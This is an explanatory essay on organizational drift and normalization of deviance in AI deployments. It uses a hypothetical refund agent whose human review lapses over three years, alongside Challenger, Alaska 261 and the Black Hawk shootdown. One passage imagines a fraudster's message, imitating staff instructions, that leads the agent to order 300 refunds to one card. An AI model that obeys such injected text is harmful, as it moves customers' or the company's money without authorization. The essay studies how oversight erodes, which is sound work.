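# Normalization of deviance and practical drift in long-running AI deployments

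## What organizational drift means around an AI system

Organizational drift is the gradual loosening of safeguards around an error-prone or dangerous technology while nothing goes badly wrong. Sociologists and safety researchers developed the idea by studying space shuttles, ferries, airliners and military helicopters. It applies to artificial intelligence when an organization runs a system for years and must repeatedly decide how closely to watch it.

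### A refund agent over three years

The company sells household goods online and receives about 400 refund requests on a working day. It buys an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, examines any photograph, compares the case with the refund policy and sends the payment. At launch, the written procedure requires a reviewer to approve every decision before money leaves the account, and six reviewers share the work. The procedure also sends claims above $50 to a human clerk and requires a written investigation of any payment outside the policy. In the third week, the agent pays one customer twice because she complained by email and again through the chat window. The team switches the agent off for two days while an engineer traces the fault and adds a rule that stops most duplicate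 payments of this kind.

After five months the reviewers are overturning about one decision in 200, and customers are complaining about refunds that wait over the weekend. The support manager lets payments go out at once and asks the reviewers to read one in ten afterwards, which is 40 a day. This seems sensible, because a mistake can cost at most $50. Three reviewers move to an understaffed team. Before Christmas the requests double to 800 a day, and stay there as the company grows. The remaining reviewers still read 40, so the sample falls from one in ten to one in twenty, though nobody decided to reduce it.

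By then the queue of larger claims is the slow part of the business. The finance manager raises the agent's limit to $150, and to $400 the next summer, assuming that reviewers are reading the decisions. Two more reviewers leave and the company does not replace them. The last one reads the sample when she has time, and later reads only the cases that customers have complained about. At the end of the third year the limit is $1,000, though the model and its instructions have not changed since the first day. Double payments turn up several times a month, and the accounts department has a code for writing them off.

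Nobody at the company feels that anything is wrong because reviewers find fewer errors even as wrong payments increase. Suppose the agent gets one decision in 200 wrong throughout, and reviewers recognize every error they read. At launch, the agent makes ten errors in a five-day week, and the reviewers stop all ten before payment. Later, with 800 requests a day and a daily sample of 40, it makes twenty errors a week, and the reviewers find one, after the money has gone out. A manager who sees only the errors found would conclude that the agent had become ten times better, although wrong payments had risen from none to about twenty a week. Relying only on complaints is even worse for detecting overpayments, since customers who receive too much money seldom report it.

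Dekker's *Why we need new accident models*, a paper on aviation accidents, describes this as an imbalance of feedback. An organization can immediately measure what it saves by doing less, just as the refund company knows exactly what five reviewers cost, but it is much harder to quantify how much it has "borrowed from safety".

### The terms, and what moved

Review, staffing, the agent's permissions and the treatment of odd results all changed at the company. Testing the model would not have revealed any of these changes, because they happened in the organization around it.

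A *check* is any act that could catch an AI system's error before it does harm, such as human review, monitoring, testing or approval. The company began with a check on every payment and ended with almost none, since complaints arrive after the harm and so don't count as checks. An *anomaly* is system behaviour that departs from what its designers or operators expected. The fiftieth double payment was still an anomaly, like the first, although the staff had stopped calling it one by then.

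A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose that in the second autumn a fraudster writes a message that imitates an instruction from the company's own staff, the agent orders 300 refunds of $390 to one card, and the bank blocks the batch as suspicious. The company has nearly lost $117,000. It could treat the event as a warning about the agent or as evidence that the bank's checks work, which would require less work from the company.

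A *clean record* is a period of use in which nobody has observed a serious failure. A company can therefore lengthen its clean record by checking less. How much the record justifies reducing checks depends on how many cases it covers and how well people examined them.

*Production pressure* is the demand for output, speed or savings that competes with safety work. In the example, it came from waiting customers, a short-staffed team and a queue of claims, all ordinary and legitimate concerns. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that this pressure gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution. At launch, the support manager would have had to show that the agent was safe before skipping a review. Two years later, an employee who wanted the reviews back would have had to show that something was wrong, but the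 company had stopped collecting the evidence needed to show it.

The two managers also relied on each other without knowing it. One cut back the reviews because the limit was low, and the other raised the limit because there were reviews. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treats this as a general weakness of systems with several overlapping defences. A breach of one defence "has no immediate, visible effect", and how far one person can safely go depends on which defences people in other departments have already weakened.

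### Four names for the process

Most of the vocabulary comes from four writers. *Normalization of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's name for the process by which a group comes to accept a departure from its own earlier standard as normal because no disaster followed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger with popularizing the term. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a *migration toward the boundary*, in which pressure to reduce cost and effort moves work toward the limit of safe operation. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of two army helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq, the American officer and organizational theorist Scott Snook coined *practical drift* for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Sidney Dekker's *drift into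 failure*, also the title of his 2011 book, means a slow movement toward an accident through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

People often credit the phrase "drift into failure" to Rasmussen. The course page *Rasmussen and practical drift*, for example, labels one step of his model "drift into failure". Rasmussen's 1997 paper does not contain the phrase. His term is "migration", and he uses the word "drift" only in passing. The mix-up probably comes from Dekker's own paper, which defines drift into failure and a few lines later supports the definition with a quotation from Rasmussen and Svedung about the "systematic migration of organizational behavior toward accidents".

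None of these terms fits every gap between a rule and what people do. Rasmussen observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by doing exactly what the rules say. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, goes further, arguing that variation in how people work is normally "a drift to success", as they learn to handle conditions the procedure doesn't cover. If the reviewers at the refund company stop opening photographs of broken four-dollar mugs, they have departed from the procedure and probably improved it. Departures are worrying when they remove a protection and nobody has asked what it was for.

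### Model drift, planned relaxation and risk compensation

Data scientists use *model drift* to mean a decline in a model's accuracy as its data change. If the refund company began to sell sofas, an agent set up to judge pictures of crockery might start to misjudge the damage. Engineers could measure this mismatch by running the agent on fresh cases with known answers, and correct it with new training or a different model. Organizational drift, by contrast, can go on for years while the agent's measured accuracy stays level. It can also delay the discovery of model drift, because a company that has let its checks lapse will notice the decline late.

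A deliberate relaxation of checks is harder to tell apart from drift. A company may openly decide to review one payment in ten, write down the evidence, name the person responsible and state what result would bring back full review. This is a decision that later readers can judge. In the refund example, the move to one in ten came close to such a decision, but the fall to one in twenty was drift because no one chose it.

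Paperwork alone cannot rule out drift, however, as the case at the centre of Dekker's paper shows. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California after the screw-and-nut assembly that moves its horizontal tail failed. When the aircraft family entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing this part every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval reached 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. The interval for a separate test of thread wear grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. The regulator agreed to the changes, and according to Dekker, nobody broke a rule. Each extension was modest compared with the previous interval, and each uneventful period became the basis for the next extension.

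As the maintenance schedule changed, so did what counted as an incident. Dekker notes that before 1985, missing a wear test at 2,500 hours could have counted as one. By 1996, missing it was normal and even approved, so there was nothing to report. Barkett and colleagues conclude more generally that normalization works more through following rules than through breaking them.

A relaxation can therefore be documented at every step and still be drift. Checking whether anyone compared the latest arrangement with the original one and the reasons for it is a more useful test than checking for a signed form. The refund company raised its limit three times, never by more than a factor of three, but no meeting agenda ever included the combined twentyfold increase.

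A deliberate strategy can also look like drift from outside. Someone may decide on an end state, expect resistance, and make the change in steps too small to provoke it. *Rasmussen and practical drift* distinguishes this strategy from drift, which is a by-product of people adapting to their work and needs no plan. If a support manager had meant from the start to abolish review and did it slowly to avoid an argument, the change would need a different explanation and a different remedy.

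*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safeguard or a better product makes one feel safer. The standard examples come from road safety. Rasmussen cites research on anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in which people adapted in ways that offset an attempt to improve safety. The psychologist Gerald Wilde called the tendency *risk homeostasis*, theorizing that people adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk steady.

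The refund company could have reached its lax arrangement by this route too. Suppose the supplier released a new version of the agent that made half as many errors, and in the same week the company raised the limit from $50 to $400 and stopped reviewing payments in advance. Each error could then cost eight times as much, so even with half as many errors, the largest possible loss per thousand decisions would be four times what it was, before counting the effect of ending the review. Rasmussen warns more generally that a redesign that widens the margin of safety can still leave a system less safe if recovery from an error has become harder.

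Drift is slower than risk compensation. Compensation can follow a single upgrade and a single meeting, while drift needs time and repetition, because people justify each step by the uneventful months since the previous one. Vaughan stresses that NASA slid gradually toward both of its shuttle disasters. The eroding seals that destroyed Challenger and the loose foam that destroyed Columbia each "had a long history". In Wilde's theory, compensation also stops once people feel as safe as they did before, whereas drift has no such limit as long as people treat every quiet period as a reason for the next step.

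Risk compensation and drift are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Rasmussen regarded risk homeostasis as one case of a more general adaptation, in which people work close to the point of losing control and adjust to how the work responds, without thinking about risk in the abstract. The finance manager's first increase fits that view. He allowed larger refunds because he believed that reviewers were checking the agent's work, which is a small example of risk compensation, and the new limit then became the starting point for the next increase. If a company keeps dated records, timing can help somewhat to tell the two apart. Changes that cluster in the weeks after an upgrade or a new safeguard suggest compensation, while changes that accumulate between upgrades, when the model has stayed the same, suggest drift.

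## Vaughan's normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she was looking for a case of misconduct by an organization not run for profit when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. NASA seemed to provide one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) described an agency that had flown for years with a faulty seal. Vaughan closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations in the commission's report and found that each action had complied with NASA's rules. She dropped her hypothesis and spent years reconstructing NASA's decision-making about the boosters, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concludes that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

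### The seals before 1984

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint behind a layer of putty, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, wanted a better joint. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, doubted that the movement mattered. The joint kept its basic design, with larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten the fit.

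According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no contact. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a primary ring burned to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage inspectors ever found on a primary ring between the segments of a recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had let through a jet of gas, and it began testing the putty while flights continued.

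Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. That December they moved the joint to "Criticality 1", NASA's category for parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Program rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. But several managers still regarded the secondary ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases, and some engineering documents listed the old category long afterwards.

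### Five steps, repeated

Vaughan found that decisions about the rings repeatedly went through five steps: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and the next launch. For example, when the tenth flight, 41-B, returned in February 1984, inspectors found burns on a primary ring in each booster. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its tracking system. In the review that followed, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal at a pressure well above that of a burning booster. Marshall's staff recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". On 30 March NASA's highest review board accepted the possibility of some erosion, and the next shuttle flew on 6 April.

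Some people raised doubts. Keith Coates of Marshall complained in a memo that Thiokol had not addressed how well a ring would seal after losing 0.065 inches. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, thought the joint was more likely to fail than the one on the older Titan rocket. More than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the sealing procedures. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and gave its final answer fifteen months later, after eight more flights.

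By then, a burned O-ring no longer surprised engineers, because it fell within a limit they had calculated. In Vaughan's account, they set that limit when they first accepted the damage, and the safe return of the next flight made it a precedent. They then judged new damage against that precedent instead of the original design.

Damage also became more common, apparently because of a safety check. Technicians blew air into each joint before launch to confirm that the rings sealed, and NASA had raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall concluded that the higher pressure was making more holes in the putty. In the first nine flights, inspectors had found only one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After the change, they found damage there on more than half of the flights.

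In January 1985, flight 51-C launched with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot blew past a primary O-ring, and heat reached the secondary ring behind it. That April, on flight 51-B, hot gas eroded a secondary ring in a nozzle joint, which meant the primary ring had failed. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2014) recounts that NASA blamed the leak-check procedure but considered the problem serious enough to place a "launch constraint" on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, regularly waived it. Six shuttles flew between the decision to impose the constraint and the Challenger launch, and four came back with eroded rings.

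On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing temperatures forecast for the morning, thirty-four people at three sites joined a teleconference. Thiokol's engineers warned that the rubber O-rings might not seal in the cold. According to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), the engineers were told they would have to prove their claim. They could not, because there had been too few tests below 12°C (about 53°F). Earlier flights did not settle the question either, since O-rings had also burned when the joints were at 75°F.

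Under the original standard, this gap in the data was a reason to wait, because nobody could show that the rings would seal. Once NASA had accepted erosion, the same gap counted against the people asking for a delay. Challenger lifted off with its joints at 31°F. A booster manager later said the launch had seemed to involve "essentially the same risk" as every flight since the first erosion.

### Three causes

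Vaughan attributes this history to three causes and argues that none would have been enough alone. One is the *production of culture*, in which the people working on the boosters created their own shared standard of acceptable risk. Managers and engineers made the decisions together, and the engineers who later opposed the launch had written the charts that declared earlier erosion acceptable. According to Vaughan, even the joint's best-known critics, Leon Ray of Marshall and Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, agreed before the teleconference that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Ray had been asking for changes since 1977, and Boisjoly had warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo. Each acceptance rested on a calculation and a safe flight, so nobody felt they were gambling.

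The *culture of production* is Vaughan's name for the wider habits that made such compromises seem normal. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and made efficiency the measure of success. Cost also decided the choice of contractor in 1973, when Thiokol won although its bid ranked last of four on design and development. Engineers learn to expect such trade-offs from their training and their employers, so production pressure can affect their decisions without anyone ordering them to cut corners. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas an eroded ring "didn't have serious economic consequences".

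*Structural secrecy* explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. The division of labour and the hierarchy hid how serious the problem was from the people who could have stopped the flights, although the damage itself was common knowledge. NASA reviewed each launch beforehand in four tiers. Engineers at the lowest tier argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the top tier the material had been cut to two pages and the time to ten minutes. NASA's outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already called it serious. The order of events also misled people, because several clean flights after a repair made the problem seem solved, and once damage had become frequent, each new case seemed routine.

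The Presidential Commission was surprised that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. This fits Vaughan's explanation of structural secrecy, as do the shrinking charts. Structural secrecy less convincingly explains why Marshall left the 1981 erosion out of the system it used to track other flight anomalies.

### Rule-following and the amoral calculator

Vaughan claims that the people at NASA mostly followed the rules, a point readers often miss. The waivers are her main example. Members of the commission were angry to learn that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint, because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan found that at NASA a waiver was a signed document that managers could issue only after an extra review backed by engineering analysis. The constraint existed to ensure that review and did not by itself stop a flight.

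Vaughan makes a similar point about the language of the documents. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. She found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. The words came from a procedure, written before the first flight, that required engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable. "Catastrophe" was also an official category and covered more than 700 parts, so Boisjoly's memo alarmed its readers less than it later alarmed the public.

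Vaughan contrasts these people with the *amoral calculator*, a decision-maker who breaks a rule when the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) criticizes the law for relying heavily on this picture when it uses punishment to deter organizations. Heavier penalties might restrain managers who knowingly trade safety for gain, but they do little to deter people who believe they are doing their jobs properly. Replacing the managers would not help much either, since their successors would work with the same budgets, precedents and reviews.

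The documents support Vaughan more firmly on the waivers than on the engineers' early views. She faults the Presidential Commission for reporting that Ray had called the design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making "no change" would be unacceptable. But the commission also quotes a 1979 memo, which Ray wrote and a colleague signed, calling Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". The 1983 waiver was irregular because NASA processed it outside the board that formally controlled program requirements, although representatives of the board signed it. These details make the early years look less harmonious than in Vaughan's account, but they don't show that anyone knowingly gambled with lives.

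### The objection from the participants

Boisjoly, who argued against the launch more vigorously than any other Thiokol engineer, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Both men recognized the danger and said so before the launch, which suggests that the managers overrode a warning they understood. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission similarly found that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

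Vaughan replies that the commission heard a one-sided account of that night. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. The booster engineers had once before obtained a two-month delay, so NASA did stop for arguments it recognized as sound. This time their case was incomplete and, in her view, they deferred to the hierarchy when their case failed. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure."

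Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. Her account explains well why the warning failed to persuade. It does not show that the managers had no choice, since colleagues with the same training and history saw the same forecast and wanted to wait. Normalization can explain the four years of accepted erosion and still leave the managers responsible for their decision the night before the launch.

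### Columbia

In the last lines of the 1996 book, Vaughan warned that NASA was again cutting budgets and that history was repeating itself. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Sedlar and colleagues note that foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions. A few months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". Days after the accident, the shuttle program manager still doubted that foam was the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan compares this remark with NASA's earlier attitude to the O-rings.

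The official investigation adopted much of her explanation, but it was not an independent test. Vaughan says in *NASA Revisited* that the investigation board called her to testify, took her on as a staff researcher and had her write a chapter of its report. NASA's downgrading of the foam is better evidence, because it happened before the accident and without her involvement. Her prediction also deserves some credit, although she gave no date and NASA could have lost another shuttle for an unrelated reason.

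### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have since applied the idea to hospitals, railways, oil rigs and chemical plants. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases, found 147 publications and kept 33 that discussed the normalization of deviance or of risk in a high-risk industry. Fourteen were about healthcare. In one example, clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, because the next operation is waiting. Eleven of the healthcare papers mentioned production pressure, but only three mentioned a gradual loss of the sense of risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

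This is weak evidence about how common the process is. Most of the 33 papers were conceptual or reused existing accident reports and case studies, and the review's tally of these types, 21 and 13, does not add up to 33. One person coded all the material, the team did not formally assess the quality of the papers, and nobody has tested the resulting model. A search for papers that use a concept will also mostly find cases where the concept seems to fit. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the idea to AI developers, cite the review as consistent evidence from every sector, but it cannot support that claim. The review shows that many specialists find the idea useful, but it does not measure how often organizations drift or how often drift ends in an accident.

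The review does mention one more direct measurement, by Dillon, Rogers and colleagues, who counted the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission and found that the numbers fell in the years before both disasters. They attribute the fall to normalization, since NASA had probably stopped reporting familiar problems that it had not solved. Vaughan (2024) describes her later book on air traffic control as a contrasting "negative case", a study of a system that mostly gets things right.

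The meaning of the term has shifted. Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures and become less sensitive to the risk. This fits the clinicians and their monitors, but NASA followed its procedures as written, and the damage they allowed kept growing. A definition that covers both cases cannot require anyone to break a written rule.

### What a case must show

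These cases all meet four conditions: a standard existed, people departed from it, they did so repeatedly without disaster, and the standard changed. The table applies these conditions to Challenger, to the refund company described earlier, and to an invented hospital. The hospital uses an AI system to draft discharge letters, but never decided how many wrong drug doses it would tolerate, who should read the letters, or when to withdraw the system. After a year, doctors are correcting a wrong dose in about 3% of letters, and nobody is concerned.

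| Condition | Challenger's seals | Refund agent | Hospital letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior standard | No hot gas reaches the rings | A double payment stops the agent until an engineer finds the fault | None |
| Departure | 0.053 inches of erosion in 1981 | Double payments pass without investigation | Nothing to depart from |
| Repetition without disaster | More erosion, and every shuttle returns | Several a month, and the company absorbs the loss | Three letters in a hundred, and no patient comes to harm |
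| Changed standard | Erosion is acceptable within a calculated limit | The accounts department has a code for writing them off | None |

The hospital does not meet the first condition of the test. It may be in more danger than the refund company, but it has not normalized a deviance. It has no earlier standard to restore, so it needs to set one. Many teams with new AI systems are in this position, and according to Barkett and colleagues, the rest of the industry's practice tends to become the baseline when there is no mature standard.

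An investigator should look at how a team first behaved before concluding that it had no standard. The refund company had no written rule about double payments, but its staff switched the agent off for two days when the first one occurred. If the hospital's pharmacist phoned the supplier about every wrong dose in the first month, but by the tenth month just corrected the letter, the hospital had a standard in practice and it has changed. The hospital may also have had an error limit for letters written by junior doctors, which it stopped applying when the software took over.

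A team can also acquire a standard by accepting its first anomalies, much as NASA acquired its limit of 0.090 inches. Suppose the hospital decides that three wrong doses in a hundred letters are tolerable. The rate rises to five, no patient is harmed for some months, and the doctors come to treat five as normal. The case then meets all four conditions. The reason for the change also matters. If the hospital had instead compared several thousand letters with the patients' charts and found that the extra errors were harmless spelling variants of drug names, it would have revised its standard because of evidence and not merely because nothing had gone wrong.

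## Rasmussen's boundary, Dekker's drift into failure and Snook's practical drift

The booster engineers in Vaughan's account saw the burned seals, argued about them and formally accepted the risk. Before many other accidents, nobody had to decide whether to accept a departure from the standard. Rasmussen, Dekker and Snook each tried to explain how an organization can come close to disaster through ordinary work that looks sensible to the people doing it.

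### The space of possible work

Rasmussen pictured a workplace as a space of possible ways to do the job, enclosed by three boundaries. The organization cannot afford the work beyond the boundary of economic failure, and staff cannot keep up with it beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload. If they cross the boundary of acceptable performance, they can lose control of the hazard, and an accident may follow if they cannot get back in time. Staff have considerable freedom inside this space because no procedure settles every detail of a job.

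Workers use their freedom to experiment, perhaps by changing the order of tasks or skipping a step on a busy day. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures, which he calls gradients, give the variations a direction. Managers press for lower costs, and workers find out what takes less effort. Suppose a team tries ten small changes, five that add a little protection and five that remove a little. If the protective changes usually take longer, the team will keep more of the changes that reduce protection, although nobody has chosen to be less safe.

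Both gradients lead away from economic failure and exhaustion, and so toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns can push the other way. In Rasmussen's diagram, they create a perceived boundary inside the real one, and the gap between the two is the margin for error. He thought campaigns work only while they continue, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops.

### Why layered defences hide the boundary

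Dangerous industries rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose staff at a chemical plant make ten dangerous errors a year, and the plant has three independent defences, each of which stops nine in ten of the errors that reach it. One error in a thousand gets past all three, so the plant can expect an accident once in a hundred years. If the staff let one defence lapse completely, the plant can expect an accident once in ten years, but it still has about a 90% chance of getting through the next year without one. If two defences lapse, the plant averages one accident a year, but more than a third of years would still pass without one.

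The lapses may also occur in different departments. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. He traces the contributing decisions to the shipyard that added heavy equipment, the designers of berths in two ports, the managers who put crews under time pressure, and truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles. Each was trying to save money or time in its own area, and none could easily judge how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used.

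Once the defences have worn down this far, a normal variation in one person's behaviour can trigger the accident. Rasmussen argues that without that act, another would very likely have triggered the accident later. Nobody can test this claim on a single accident, but it explains why he thought investigators learned little from finding the last person who made a mistake.

### Dekker's five features and Flight 261

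Dekker's 2011 book relies more on complexity theory and less on a picture of boundaries. It lists five features of drift into failure: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to initial conditions, unruly technology (equipment that behaves in ways its designers did not foresee), and protective bodies that take part in the drift. The Alaska Airlines crash of 31 January 2000 shows all five.

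The aircraft, an MD-83, had a steel screw that turned inside a fixed nut to tilt the horizontal tail. The nut was the part designed to wear, and grease slowed the wear. On Flight 261 the nut's threads failed, the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch, and all 88 people on board died. In its official accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed excessive wear resulting from the airline's insufficient lubrication. According to BTW Media, about 90% of the threads' thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off.

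Scarcity and competition gave the airline a reason to grease the part less often. Its final interval was eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours, which implies that each aircraft flew roughly 320 hours a month. At that rate, greasing the part every 300 to 350 hours, as the manufacturer originally recommended, would have taken each aircraft out of service about once a month, and the airline would have lost revenue each time.

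The airline lengthened the interval in steps of no more than 60% each, but the final interval was more than seven times the manufacturer's original upper figure. BTW Media gives the airline's first interval as about 500 hours instead of 700, which would make the total increase larger.

The initial conditions were design decisions from the 1960s. The manufacturer's previous airliner, the DC-8, had two of these screws, while the new family had one, with a metal tube inside it as a backup. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the designers expected the assembly to last 30,000 flight hours and required no periodic inspections until 1966, after several assemblies had shown excessive wear. The NTSB found that the aircraft had no fail-safe mechanism for a total loss of the nut's threads. As a result, the decisions other people made about grease decades later mattered far more than they would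 have with a second screw.

The technology was unruly because, after 1997, the threads wore about ten times as fast as the designers expected. *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adds that dry residue plugged the passage carrying grease to the threads. A mechanic could therefore have applied grease that never reached them.

Mechanics could detect the wear by pulling on the tail with a special fixture and measuring how far the screw moved within the nut, according to AVM Magazine. A new assembly had less than 0.010 inches of play, and the airline had to replace any assembly with more than 0.040. The aircraft had its last test in late September 1997, at 17,699 flight hours. The airline's test interval was by then 30 months, so the next test was due around the end of March 2000, two months after the crash. At the usual rate of flying, the aircraft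 had flown nearly 9,000 hours since the last test. An interval half as long would have required one more test before the crash.

The FAA, the protective body in this case, took part by approving the longer intervals for both greasing and testing. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports the investigators' conclusions that the agency repeatedly allowed the reductions in maintenance "without good reason" and that its surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. Because the FAA had approved the changes, the airline had not departed from any standard that anyone outside it was still enforcing.

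The longer intervals do not explain the crash on their own. After the accident, operators across the United States inspected their aircraft of this type. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) says that six of Alaska's 34 aircraft had reportable problems, and five of them failed the wear test. US Airways greased its 62 aircraft at practically the same interval, 2,500 hours, and found no such problems, though it should have found about eleven if the interval alone explained them.

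The NTSB's wording allows for this difference, since it said that the longer interval raised the chance that a missed or inadequate greasing would cause excessive wear. One missed greasing leaves the part without fresh grease for 700 hours at a 350-hour interval, and for 5,100 hours at a 2,550-hour interval. US Airways may have had the same thin margin and done the greasing properly. Dekker's point that nobody broke a rule therefore holds for the approved intervals but much less well for the greasing. His five features explain how the airline lost its margin for error, but not why its mechanics needed that margin when those at another airline did not.

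### Snook's cycle and the Black Hawk shootdown

Snook focused on what happens between groups. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he had spent almost twenty years in uniform and was himself a victim of friendly fire. His theory has two variables. One is coupling, or how tightly an organization's units depend on each other at a given moment. The other is whether people act according to the rules or the task in front of them.

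An organization moves through four states as these variables change. In the designed state, planners imagine the most dangerous situation, in which every unit depends closely on the others, and write detailed rules for it. In the engineered state, the operation has begun and people follow the rules, but on most days the units hardly affect each other. The rules then seem a waste of time, and in the applied state each unit adapts its practice to its own work. This state can last for years, because units that seldom interact don't find out how much their practices differ, and each assumes that the others still follow the original plan. The new habits become, in Snook's words, "legitimized through unremarkable repetition" (quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*). The failed state begins when events suddenly make the units depend on each other again while each is still working in its own way.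 The organization then writes stricter rules, which will suit quiet days even less, and the cycle can start again.

Snook developed the theory from an accident over northern Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the area north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. US Air Force fighters patrolled the area, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officers and officials to meetings on the ground. The crew of an AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station, controlled both the fighters and the helicopters.

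The plan treated all these flights as a single operation. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered, and everyone inside it was supposed to use the same identification code. In practice the fighters and helicopters had little to do with each other. The fighters flew high on a fixed schedule, while the helicopters flew low through the valleys and often changed their plans. Over time the Army and the Air Force began to treat the helicopters as an exception, and the helicopters regularly entered before the search. Their crews kept using the code meant for flights outside the zone and stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. None of this caused trouble on an ordinary day.

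On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks were already in the zone when two F-15 fighters arrived to search it. The pilots detected aircraft they had no reason to expect. Their electronic equipment did not identify the helicopters as friendly, and the controllers on the AWACS did not warn the pilots. They flew past for a closer look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board.

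The operation's good record had encouraged confidence among senior leaders. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* opens with a 1993 statement by Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall that such peacekeeping flights "have not required special training programs" and that briefings before each mission were enough.

Snook's theory explains well why nobody had corrected the separate codes and frequencies, since each was harmless until the day the two groups met. Drift had also deprived the pilots of information, but the theory explains less well why they misidentified helicopters they could see. Because Snook built the theory from this accident, the accident cannot count as a test of it.

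Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going Solid*, describe a similar sudden coupling in hospitals, where units that normally run fairly independently can become dependent on one another. When every bed is full, for example, surgeons cannot start an operation until intensive care has moved a patient to a ward, and the ward cannot take that patient until it has sent somebody home. Delays that each unit used to absorb then spread to all of them. They present their model as a description, not a guide to how hospitals should run.

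### Comparison with Vaughan

The theories overlap, and one accident can fit several of them. They differ in where they would have an investigator look.

| Theory | What moves | What drives it | Does anyone see a departure? | What triggers the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan's normalization of deviance | A group's standard of acceptable risk | Precedent, production pressure and structural secrecy | Yes, but the group has explained and accepted it | A known fault meets conditions outside past experience, such as the cold before Challenger's launch |
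| Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary | Everyday work, toward the limit of safe operation | Pressure to reduce cost and effort | Seldom, because the remaining defences mask each lapse | A normal variation in somebody's work |
| Dekker's drift into failure | The whole organization, including its approved limits and its regulator | Scarcity, and small decisions that each look reasonable | Usually not, because the official standard moves as well | Technology behaves unexpectedly after the margin has gone |
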